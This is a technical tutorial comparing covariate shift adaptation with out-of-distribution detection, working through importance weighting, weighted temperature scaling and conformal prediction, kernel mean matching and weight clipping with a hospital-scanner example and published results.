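# Covariate shift adaptation and out-of-distribution detection: what each needs to know about the target distribution

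## Two problems, and the data each method is allowed to see

Covariate shift adaptation and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection are two ways to cope when a machine learning model has to work on data that differs from its training data. Adaptation changes the model's predictions, or its confidence in them, to suit the new data. OOD detection leaves the predictions unchanged and flags inputs that look unlike the training data, so that a person or a fallback system can take over. Most adaptation methods need a sample of the new data, but most detectors don't, which is a large part of their appeal.

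Standard training assumes that the examples a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training examples, but in practice they often don't. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the patients from the students almost perfectly, but the two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking, and real patients would probably not differ from healthy people in those ways.

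### What changes between source and target

Call the distribution behind the labelled training data the source, $P$, and the distribution of the data the deployed model meets the target, $Q$. Each is a joint distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and each factors into how often an input turns up and which label goes with it:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X).$$

Distribution shift means that $P(X,Y) \neq Q(X,Y)$. Covariate shift is the case where only the first factor moves ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable):

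$$P(X) \neq Q(X), \qquad P(Y \mid X) = Q(Y \mid X).$$

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) puts the same formula under "individual selection bias". Its example is a classifier trained on photographs of chairs and bikes that must then recognise paintings of them. The correct label for a chair is the same in both, but the classifier may fail to recognise a painted one.

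For a case with numbers, take an invented classifier that reads medical scans. In the source data 90% of the scans come from a standard scanner, and the classifier gets 95% of those right. The other 10% come from a portable scanner, and there it gets 60% right. Its accuracy on the source is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.915.$$

A new hospital now buys the system. Its wards rely on portable machines, so 40% of its scans are standard and 60% portable:

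$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.60 = 0.74.$$

Accuracy has fallen from 91.5% to 74% only because the mix of scans has changed. The classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of scan, and the rules for assigning labels are the same. Such shifts are common in medicine. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, lists image quality, acquisition protocol and subject group among the things that vary between centres without changing what the scan shows.

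Semantic shift is the arrival of inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of labels in the training data, then under semantic shift

$$Q(Y \notin \mathcal{Y}) > 0.$$

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a fox shown to a classifier whose only categories are dog and cat, so either answer is wrong.

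Suppose a third kind of scan, absent from the training data, also starts to arrive at the new hospital. This is semantic shift if the scan shows a condition outside the label set. If it shows the usual conditions through an unfamiliar machine, the labels still apply and the shift is covariate, but it is more severe than a change in the mix because the source data contain no examples of these scans. The medical survey uses "covariate shift" only for something close to this second case, an image with at least one covariate unlike that of any training sample. By that definition the extra portable scans would not count as shifted, though they cause all the harm in the arithmetic above.

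The term "concept shift" is also used inconsistently. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use it for new classes, and Tamang and colleagues treat "concept" and "semantic" shift as the same. Other writers reserve it for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ among existing labels. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, define it as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays fixed, for instance because the annotators changed their method. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States.

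The distinction matters because it affects what a method can detect. A fox looks at least a little different from a dog, so a method that examines inputs has some chance of noticing it, but a changed definition may not alter the inputs at all. If the doctors at the new hospital began to count smaller nodules as positive, the scans would look exactly as before, and no method that uses only scans could detect the change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog a cat. Without labels, nobody could distinguish that world from one where nothing had happened.

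### Confidence, and how to measure its error

A classifier usually reports a confidence along with its answer. Confidence calibration means that the number matches the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label and $C$ for the confidence,

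$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

No finite sample can verify this for every value of $p$, so the usual measure groups predictions into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin and weights the gaps by the share of predictions in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

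where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, out of $M$ bins and $n$ predictions.

Suppose the scan classifier reports 97% confidence on every standard scan and 80% on every portable one. With ten bins of equal width, only two hold any predictions, and the gaps are 0.02 and 0.20. On the source data,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.9 \times |0.95 - 0.97| + 0.1 \times |0.60 - 0.80| = 0.038.$$

At the new hospital,

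$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.4 \times |0.95 - 0.97| + 0.6 \times |0.60 - 0.80| = 0.128.$$

The error has more than tripled, again only because the mix of scans changed. A bad gap that had little effect on the error when it applied to a tenth of the scans now applies to most of them.

How much shift harms calibration depends on how closely the classifier's confidence tracks the difficulty of each input. A classifier that reported 91.5% on every scan would have an ECE of zero on the source and 0.175 at the new hospital. One that reported 95% on standard scans and 60% on portable ones would have an ECE of zero in both places and under any other mix of the two scan types. In practice, shift tends to make calibration worse. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration worsened as the data moved away from the source.

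ECE takes absolute values, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out. A model can also have a low ECE and poor accuracy. For example, a model that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it might not be accurate enough for a hospital to use.

### A corrected answer or a flag

The two tasks differ most plainly in what they return. Adaptation returns an answer for every input, with the prediction or the confidence corrected for the target. At the new hospital, this might mean retraining the classifier so that portable scans count for more, or lowering the expected accuracy from 91.5% to 74%. Detection scores how unlike the source data an input is and returns a flag when the score passes a threshold.

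In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) divide the work by type of shift. Under covariate shift, the label set stays the same, and they expect a model to still predict correctly. Under semantic shift, none of the available labels is right, and the model should decline to predict. Tian and colleagues observe the same split in the literature, where detection research concentrates on new classes and calibration research on changes of style.

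The boundary is less clear than this suggests. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as separate axes and describes a use for detecting each. A semantic shift detector could flag a bicycle as an unknown object, while a covariate shift detector could flag that a system is now running at night, when the objects are familiar but its performance will probably drop. Yang and colleagues call flagging covariate shift controversial because it works against the aim of making models generalise, but they allow exceptions in high-risk work such as medical image classification, where a developer may want the model to refuse any input that differs from its training data.

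If the detector flags all the portable scans, the classifier reads the remaining scans at 95% accuracy, but the hospital's staff must read 60% of the total themselves. If it flags none of them because the source data also contained portable scans, accuracy is 74% and no warning appears. The case for flagging is much stronger for the third kind of scan, because the source data offer nothing to base a correction on. An adaptation method applied anyway would produce an answer that the data don't support.

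### The 2016 agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning systems, covers both tasks in its chapter "Robustness to Distributional Change". It assumes plenty of labelled data at training time and little or none at deployment. The model should often perform well on the new distribution, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request help from a person.

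Adaptation addresses the agenda's first goal. Detection is one attempt at the second, which is to warn of bad performance, but it fits that goal only loosely because a detector warns of unfamiliar inputs. In the scanner example, the classifier's training data included portable scans, yet it still gets 40% of such scans wrong.

The agenda's examples include a cleaning robot that learned to use harsh materials on factory floors and then uses them in an office, and speech recognisers that learned from clean recordings and make confident mistakes on noisy ones. It describes two weaknesses of covariate shift methods. Reweighting the training examples by how much more likely each is under the target distribution gives very noisy estimates unless the training and target distributions are close. Worse, the assumption that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same is untestable because it concerns labels that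 nobody has at deployment, so a system that relies on it can fail silently. The agenda presents estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled target data as more promising. This could work even where accurate prediction is impossible, since the correct estimate would then be a high error rate. The agenda also discusses what should happen after a system flags an unfamiliar input, and notes that in an emergency there may be no time to consult anyone.

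Later agendas kept both concerns. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists them under separate headings, robustness and monitoring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, still cites the 2016 paper when discussing distributional change, and adds that the learned relationship between inputs and labels may no longer hold even when the inputs look familiar.

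### Five levels of access to the target

Methods for both tasks differ in how much information about the target distribution they can use, and comparisons between them often get this difference wrong.

Methods at the bottom of the scale have no access to target data. The developer fixes everything before deployment, and the method does not adapt to the data that arrives. Domain generalisation is one example. It trains on source data alone, often from several sources, in the hope of learning features that carry over. Ordinary temperature scaling is another. It divides a classifier's raw outputs by a single number, which changes its confidence but not its predicted class. Guo and colleagues choose that number on held-out data and state that training, validation and test data must all come from the same distribution.

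The next level of access is the single input being judged. Most OOD detectors work at this level, as do methods that lower confidence when an input lies far from the training data. Xiao and Snoek also describe a few methods that adapt a model to one unlabelled image. A single input gives no information about proportions in the target data. A portable scan at the new hospital looks just like a portable scan in the source data, so one cannot infer from it that such scans now make up 60% of the total.

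An unlabelled batch of a hundred scans from the new hospital would be enough to show roughly how the mix had changed. Density-ratio weighting, the reweighting that the 2016 agenda discussed, starts from such a sample. It needs the inputs but not their labels, as *Dive into Deep Learning* stresses, and it requires that every input possible under the target was also possible under the source. The third kind of scan violates this requirement, so its weight would be infinite. Methods at this level also differ in when they use the batch. According to Xiao and Snoek, domain adaptation uses target inputs during training, source-free adaptation uses the whole target set after training but before any predictions, and test-time adaptation uses them as the predictions are made. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) presents a test-time method that makes a model's predictions more confident.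 The method works on batches because with a single prediction it could succeed trivially by giving all the probability to the leading class.

A batch of this kind usually comes with the further assumption that source and target share the same label set, which MIT's machine learning lecture notes, *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024), describe as necessary when there are no target labels. This assumption may not hold for real traffic, which is an unlabelled mixture of familiar, shifted and novel inputs. Yang and colleagues describe detectors that train on such "in-the-wild" data, which a deployed classifier accumulates with little extra effort and which matches the target better than data collected offline. A mixture ranks higher here than a batch, even if it is no larger, because it also carries information about the novel inputs, although the method has to work out which ones they are.

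The highest level of access is labelled target data. With confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital, its staff could fine-tune the classifier, recalibrate its confidence, or count its mistakes. This is also the only level at which a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ can be observed directly.

Examples of other unfamiliar data, which the literature calls outliers, do not fit on this scale because they do not come from the target. In outlier exposure, the developer collects inputs that belong to none of the model's classes and trains the detector to treat them as foreign. Yang and colleagues report that this can improve detection a great deal, but that the gain depends on how closely the chosen outliers resemble the unfamiliar inputs that later arrive. For example, a scan reader trained to reject holiday photographs may have learned very little about detecting images from a new scanner.

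| Access to the target | At the new hospital | Families of methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing before or during use | Domain generalisation; temperature scaling on source data |
| The single input | The scan now under judgement | Most OOD detectors; distance-based confidence correction; single-image adaptation |
| Unlabelled batch | Recent scans of known conditions, without diagnoses | Density-ratio weighting; domain adaptation; source-free and most test-time adaptation |
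| Unlabelled mixture | The raw archive, third kind of scan included | Detectors trained on in-the-wild data |
| Labelled target data | Scans with confirmed diagnoses | Fine-tuning; recalibration on the target |
| *Separate:* outliers | Unrelated images collected elsewhere | Outlier exposure |

Methods that build a graph over data points have no fixed row in the table, because their place depends on whether the graph includes target inputs. Tuning can also move a method up the table. A detector trained only on source data has still used target data if its developer chose a threshold or another setting by trying it on target examples. Generalized ODIN, one of the detectors that Yang and colleagues review, avoids this by selecting its settings on source data only.

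## The case for adapting with unlabelled target samples

Under covariate shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in the source and the target, so the developer can learn how labels depend on inputs from the labelled source data. The developer lacks only the frequency of each kind of input in the target, which can be estimated from unlabelled target inputs. These are usually easy to collect. The new hospital in the scanner example produces scans from its first day, while confirmed diagnoses take doctors' time and may come much later.

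### Importance weighting

Let $f$ be the model and $\ell(f(x), y)$ its loss on an input $x$ with label $y$. The developer wants the average loss under the target but has labels only for the source. With $p$ and $q$ for the source and target densities of the inputs,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(f(X),Y)] &= \int q(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),Y)\mid X=x]\,dx\\
&= \int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),Y)\mid X=x]\,dx\\
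&= \mathbb{E}_{P}[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)], \qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The inner expectation has no subscript because it is the same for both distributions under covariate shift. The second line multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, which is valid only if $p(x) > 0$ wherever $q(x) > 0$. The density ratio $w(x)$ is how common an input is under the target relative to the source, and importance weighting multiplies each source example's loss by this ratio. The last line contains no target labels.

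In the scanner example, standard scans make up 90% of the source and 40% of the target, so their weight is $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$. Portable scans go from 10% to 60%, so theirs is 6. The weighted accuracy on source data is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.4}{0.9} \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 6 \times 0.60 = 0.38 + 0.36 = 0.74,$$

which is the true accuracy at the new hospital, found without a single diagnosis from it. The same weights can serve for retraining, in which case a mistake on a portable scan counts 13.5 times as much as one on a standard scan.

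To find the weights, the developer could estimate $p$ and $q$ separately and divide, but density estimates tend to be poor for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. A classifier offers a way round this. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, pool the source and target inputs, mark each source input $C=0$ and each target input $C=1$, and train a classifier to predict $C$. By Bayes' rule,

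$$\frac{\Pr(C=1\mid x)}{\Pr(C=0\mid x)} = \frac{\Pr(C=1)}{\Pr(C=0)}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The classifier's odds are therefore the density ratio times a constant that depends only on the sizes of the two samples. A pool of 1,000 scans from each hospital contains 100 portable scans from the source and 600 from the target. A good classifier gives a portable scan a probability of $600/700$ of coming from the target, which is odds of 6. For standard scans, the counts are 900 and 400, so the odds are 0.44.

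Sometimes a summary can replace the target inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that will not share which patients have a sensitive attribute but reports the fraction who do. If patients with the attribute are alike in both hospitals, and so are patients without it, the density ratio is the ratio of the two hospitals' fractions. Similarly, instead of sending scans, the new hospital could tell the developer that 60% of them are portable.

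### What large weights cost

Weighting does not create information. The source data contain few portable scans, and after weighting those few must stand in for most of the target. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the effective sample size,

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

In a calibration set of 1,000 source scans, 900 have weight 0.44 and 100 have weight 6. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,778, so the effective sample size is $\hat{n} = 1{,}000{,}000/3{,}778 \approx 265$. An accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points when measured on 1,000 equally weighted scans, and about 2.7 points when measured on 265.

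The effective sample size shrinks as the two distributions move further apart. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) bounds the variance of a weighted loss by the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far the target departs from the source. In its simplest form, the divergence equals the average squared weight under the source. That average is 3.78 in the scanner example, and dividing 1,000 by 3.78 again gives an effective sample size of 265. A shift that put weights of 60 on one scan in a hundred would reduce it much further.

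For the third kind of scan $p(x) = 0$, so it has no finite weight however many source scans the developer collects. Suppose it makes up 10% of the new hospital's scans and the rest keep their 40:60 mix. The weighted source data then give correct predictions on $0.9 \times 0.74 = 66.6\%$ of all scans, and the third kind could add 0 to 10 percentage points, so the true accuracy is between 66.6% and 76.6%. In practice, developers often rescale the weights to average 1. The estimate is then 74%, which is the accuracy on only the other 90% of scans.

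Estimated weights can be infinite even where the true weights are finite. When Tibshirani and colleagues used random forests as the source/target classifier, the estimated probability of being a target input was exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which made the weight infinite. They capped the probabilities at 0.99 to keep the weights finite.

### Weighted temperature scaling

Early work on domain adaptation focused on accuracy. Pampari and Ermon pointed out that an adapted model's confidence can still be badly wrong. They trained a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits and adapted it to USPS, another set of handwritten digits, where it reached 70% accuracy. It was still far from calibrated on USPS after temperature scaling on MNIST validation data.

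In a simulation from the same paper, source and target inputs follow Gaussian distributions with different covariances, the labelling rule is the same in both, and the classifier has not learned that rule exactly. After calibration on source data, 70–80% of source points with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 are positive, as they should be, but nearly 100% of target points in that range are positive. A classifier that had learned the true $P(Y \mid X)$ would have been calibrated on both distributions, so the shift caused miscalibration only because the classifier already had errors.

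Pampari and Ermon's remedy is to apply importance weights to whatever loss the calibration method minimises. For temperature scaling, with $z_i$ for the logits of source example $i$ and $y_i$ for its label,

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T}\; -\sum_i w(x_i)\,\log \operatorname{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}.$$

The developer uses the unlabelled target inputs only once, after training, to fit the source/target classifier. To reduce variance, that classifier works on the network's internal features instead of raw pixels. In the simulation, weighting the source examples by the true density ratios brought calibration close to what target labels would have given. Two other methods from 2020 also weight the source examples: Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift (CPCS), by Park and colleagues, and TransCal.

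Suppose the scanner classifier has two classes, with 97% confidence on standard scans (95% right) and 80% on portable ones (60% right). Fitting the temperature on unweighted source data gives $T \approx 1.24$ and lowers the two confidences to 94.3% and 75.4%. At the new hospital, the expected calibration error falls from 0.128 to 0.095. Weighted fitting gives $T \approx 1.65$, confidences of 89.1% and 69.8%, and an error of 0.082. The gain is modest even though the weights are exactly right, because a single temperature has to correct two kinds of scan with different gaps between confidence and accuracy. After weighted fitting, the classifier is underconfident on standard scans (89.1% confidence, 95% accuracy) and still overconfident on portable ones (69.8% confidence, 60% accuracy).

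### Weighted conformal prediction

Instead of a single prediction, conformal prediction outputs a set of labels, or an interval for a numerical outcome, that contains the truth with a chosen probability such as 90%. In the usual "split" version, the developer trains a model and then gives each held-out calibration example a nonconformity score $V_i$, which is high when the true label fits the prediction badly. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. The threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of these scores, and the prediction set for a new input contains every label that scores no higher. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its true label's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, but a bad model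 will produce large sets.

Under covariate shift the ranks are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this with a weighted quantile. For a new input $x$ and $n$ calibration examples, let

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1}(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

The prediction set, for a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, is

$$\hat{C}(x) = \Bigl\{y : s(x,y) \le \mathrm{Quantile}\Bigl(1-\alpha;\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i(x)\,\delta_{V_i} + p_{n+1}(x)\,\delta_\infty\Bigr)\Bigr\},$$

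where $s(x,y)$ is the score of label $y$ and $\delta_v$ puts all its mass at $v$. The mass at infinity stands for the new example's own score, which nobody knows yet. With the true weights, the set covers the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, on average over calibration sets and new inputs.

The term at infinity enlarges the prediction set for rare inputs. With only 50 calibration scans, 45 standard and 5 portable, the weights sum to 50, and a new portable scan puts $6/56 = 10.7\%$ of the mass at infinity. Because this exceeds 10%, the threshold for 90% coverage is infinite and the set contains every possible label. A scan of the third kind, with infinite weight, would get the same uninformative but valid set however large the calibration set was. Capping the weights removes this protection. If the source/target classifier's probabilities stop at 0.99 and the two samples are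 equally large, no weight can exceed 99. Against 2,000 calibration scans, this is about 5% of the total, so the method returns an ordinary-looking set even for a scan unlike anything in the source data.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA aerofoils, each with five input variables. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression on one part of the data and computed scores on another. They resampled the test points so that some values of two inputs became more common. The method's intervals were meant to cover 90% of outcomes.

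| Test data | Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weights from a source/target classifier | 91.0% |

Logistic regression and random forests both gave the 91.0% figure. Coverage varied more from split to split with weighting than it had without a shift. The unweighted method had almost the same spread on unshifted data with only $\hat{n}$ calibration points, so the smaller effective sample accounts for the extra variation.

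This is good evidence that the mathematics works, but the conditions were favourable. Resampling created the shift, so $P(Y \mid X)$ could not change and every target input was also possible under the source. The inputs had only five dimensions. Logistic regression also had the correct form for this density ratio, and the random forests, which did not, sometimes produced much longer intervals.

### Matching averages and refusing some inputs

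Research published in 2026 mostly tries to keep the weights from running wild. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, avoid the source/target classifier and use kernel mean matching. A kernel is a measure of similarity between inputs, and it defines a feature map $\varphi$. Given calibration inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and unlabelled target inputs $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the method picks weights that bring the weighted average of the calibration features close to $\mu_Q$, the plain average of $\varphi$ over the target inputs:

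$$\min_{w}\ \Bigl\|\mu_Q - \tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i w_i\,\varphi(x_i)\Bigr\|^2 \quad\text{with } 0 \le w_i \le B \text{ and } |\bar{w} - 1| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average weight. The upper limit $B$ rules out extreme weights from the start. The weights then go into the weighted quantile.

The paper also bounds the error in coverage. One part of the bound grows with the remaining mismatch between the weighted source and the target, and the other shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. The bound shows that the weights have to trade off reducing the mismatch against keeping the effective sample size large, but it is loose. With an effective sample size of 265 and 90% confidence, the second part alone allows coverage to miss the intended level by 37 percentage points.

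A selective version handles target inputs that have no counterpart in the source. It gives each target input its own weight $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1, and chooses these weights together with the source weights while keeping the average $\alpha_j$ at or above a set minimum. Target inputs that the source cannot match tend to get weights near 0. The method drops those inputs, repeats the matching on the rest, and makes predictions only for the inputs it kept. At the new hospital, the third kind of scan should be among the first inputs dropped. This is close to OOD detection, except that the method assesses each target input against a batch of others.

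Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested both versions on five tasks of predicting molecular properties, such as toxicity. In each task, the test set was the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of the dataset. They measured the gap between actual and intended coverage, averaged over intended levels from 50% to 90%. A value of 0.10 means an average gap of 10 percentage points.

| Task | No weights | Logistic classifier | Best earlier density estimate | Kernel matching | Selective matching |
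|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutagenicity) | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 0.409 | 0.073 | 0.103 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| BBB (blood–brain barrier) | 0.424 | 0.396 | 0.329 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| HIV (activity against the virus) | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 0.013 |

The headline 55% reduction in the gap, relative to the earlier density estimate, comes from the selective version, which the researchers set to keep only half of the test molecules. Ordinary kernel matching, which keeps every molecule, reduces the average gap by about 19%. On the HIV task, weights from a logistic classifier gave worse results than using no weights. On the blood–brain barrier task, even the selective version missed its intended coverage by 21 points on average, so a user who asked for 90% coverage could have been badly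 misled.

### Clipping the weights and paying for it

A small shift can produce large weights. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) gives a family of examples that includes the following one. Source inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional unit cube. The target has the same distribution, except that 5% of its inputs come from a corner cube with sides of one half. The corner holds only $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, of the source, so the weight is about 52 there and 0.95 elsewhere. On average, about one in 1,000 calibration points falls in the corner, and 38% of calibration sets of that size have none there. Learning the weights is harder still, because if the target sample has many inputs in the corner and the source sample has none, an estimator with no upper limit on the weights will overstate the weight there.

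Wang and Goel's method limits the weights while it learns them. It builds on least-squares importance fitting, which minimises

$$R(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)^2] - \mathbb{E}_Q[w(X)].$$

Since $\mathbb{E}_Q[w] = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,w^*]$ for the true ratio $w^*$, this equals $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_P[(w-w^*)^2]$ plus a constant. Samples of source and target inputs are enough to estimate it. The new method searches only among functions of the form $\min(w(x), B)$. Earlier researchers had clipped weights after fitting them, as a numerical precaution.

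Clipping throws away some of the target's mass, and the loss is

$$\Delta_B = \mathbb{E}_P[\max(w^*(X)-B,\,0)] = 1 - \mathbb{E}_P[\min(w^*(X),B)].$$

True weights average 1 over the source, so the amount by which the average clipped weight falls below 1 measures the loss. The developer can estimate this amount from source inputs alone. The method then runs weighted conformal prediction at a coverage level raised by the estimated $\Delta_B$ plus a small allowance for sampling error.

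Whether clipping is worthwhile depends on how the weights are distributed. In the scanner example, clipping at $B=5$ raises the effective sample size only from 265 to about 303, and $\Delta_B$ is 0.1. A hospital that wanted 90% coverage would therefore have to request 100%, and every prediction set would contain every label. Clipping is more useful in Wang and Goel's example of a heavy-tailed ratio, $w^*(x) = 1/(2\sqrt{x})$ for inputs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The ratio's average square is infinite, which is very bad for ordinary weighting, but $\Delta_B$ is only $1/(4B)$, so clipping at 5 requires just five percentage points of extra coverage.

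Their main theorem is stronger than the earlier one in that it holds with high probability for the particular calibration set the developer has. The data it requires does not grow with the extremes of the true ratio, but it does grow with the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many unlabelled target inputs. The theorem also allows undercoverage if the true ratio is not among the functions that the method searches. The developer cannot estimate this misspecification, and a value of only 0.005, in the paper's units, would allow coverage to fall 20 points short.

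The real-data test used iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs, with 182 wildlife species to recognise. In each of 30 trials, Wang and Goel drew 20 camera locations from the training data and 20 new ones. They used half of the new photographs, without labels, to fit the weights and the other half for evaluation. The intended coverage was 80%, and unweighted conformal prediction fell well below it on average. Weighted conformal prediction achieved the intended coverage on average with or without clipping, but the clipped version varied least between trials. Setting the clipping limit $B$ to 40 or 80 caused significant undercoverage, and Wang and Goel warn that cross-validation can be an unreliable way to choose $B$.

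### Is matching the inputs necessary at all?

Weighting tries to make the source inputs resemble the target inputs as a whole. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that calibration needs less. Let $S = f(X)$ be the vector of confidence scores that a classifier gives to an input. Under covariate shift, a given $S$ means the same thing in source and target, $P(Y_k=1 \mid S) = Q(Y_k=1 \mid S)$ for every class $k$, if and only if

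$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P(X\mid S)}\bigl[P(Y_k=1\mid X)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q(X\mid S)}\bigl[P(Y_k=1\mid X)\bigr].$$

Among inputs that receive the same scores, the average true probability of each class has to be equal in both distributions, though the inputs themselves may differ. This follows quickly from the law of total expectation, and it is useful because it shows what a calibration method has to match.

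The paper's example has one input variable, $X$. Source inputs follow a normal distribution centred on $-0.5$, and target inputs follow one centred on $+0.5$. The classifier gives class 1 a score of $1 - 0.25X^2$, while the true probability of class 1 is $1 - 0.5|X|$ (both formulas give valid probabilities only for $X$ between $-2$ and 2). A score of 0.75 occurs at $X=-1$ and $X=1$, and the true probability at both points is 0.5. The source has more inputs near $-1$ and the target has more near 1, but the score is too high by 0.25 in both cases. The overall calibration error also stays the same, because the two distributions are mirror images of each other and both formulas are symmetric about zero.

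The scanner example shows why the last step depends on the symmetry. The classifier with confidences of 97% and 80% meets the condition because each confidence level contains only one kind of scan, yet its calibration error more than tripled at the new hospital. The condition protects a model that is already well calibrated on the source at every confidence level. The classifier that reports 91.5% for every scan violates the condition because its single level contains both kinds.

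Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss. They average the difference between its two sides over the scores that occur in the target, and add the result to the ordinary classification loss. This method uses target inputs earlier than the others do, because it trains on batches of them. It doesn't need a density ratio, but it needs $P(Y \mid X)$, which is unknown, so a second output layer trained on source labels estimates it. For target inputs far from the source data, that estimate is an extrapolation, and there are no target labels to check it against.

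The main results concern three collections of digit images: MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. Each served in turn as the target, with the other two as the source, and the researchers tried three networks on each. The new loss gave the lowest calibration error among the practical methods in eight of the nine cases, and changed accuracy by about two points at most. These are the figures for the LeNet-5 network, in per cent:

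| Target | No calibration | Source temperature scaling | TransCal | Best other method | New loss | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS | 22.9 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |

The gains are large over no calibration but small over the best competing method. On MNIST and USPS that method is PseudoCal, which mixes images to imitate the target, and on SVHN it is a method based on distributionally robust learning. On the hardest shift, shown in the last column, using unlabelled inputs removed about two thirds of the calibration error, but confidence and accuracy still differed by more than 20 points on average.

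### What the target inputs are used for

All of these methods need a batch of unlabelled target inputs, but they put it to work at different steps.

| Method | Target data | Step that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted temperature scaling | Unlabelled batch | After training, to fit the source/target classifier |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Unlabelled batch, plus the input under judgement | To fit the weights; the new input's weight then enters its own threshold |
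| Kernel mean matching | The unlabelled inputs that need predictions | After training, to choose the weights; the selective version also uses them to decide which inputs to answer |
| Clipped weighting | Unlabelled batch | To fit the clipped ratio |
| Expectation consistency loss | Unlabelled batches | Throughout the training of the classifier |

Weighted temperature scaling uses the target inputs only to tell source from target. It fits the temperature on source examples and does not use the model's confidence on the target. In the doctoral thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) argues that this is why such methods fail in practice. Penso compared them over nine pairs of source and target styles from Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in four visual styles, using a version of calibration error with equal numbers of predictions in each bin. For networks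 adapted with a method called CDAN+E, the average error was 31.3% without calibration, 16.7% after plain temperature scaling on source data, 24.4% with CPCS and 22.1% with TransCal. CPCS and TransCal also did worse on average than plain source scaling with the two other adaptation methods Penso tried, and again on a second benchmark, Office-31.

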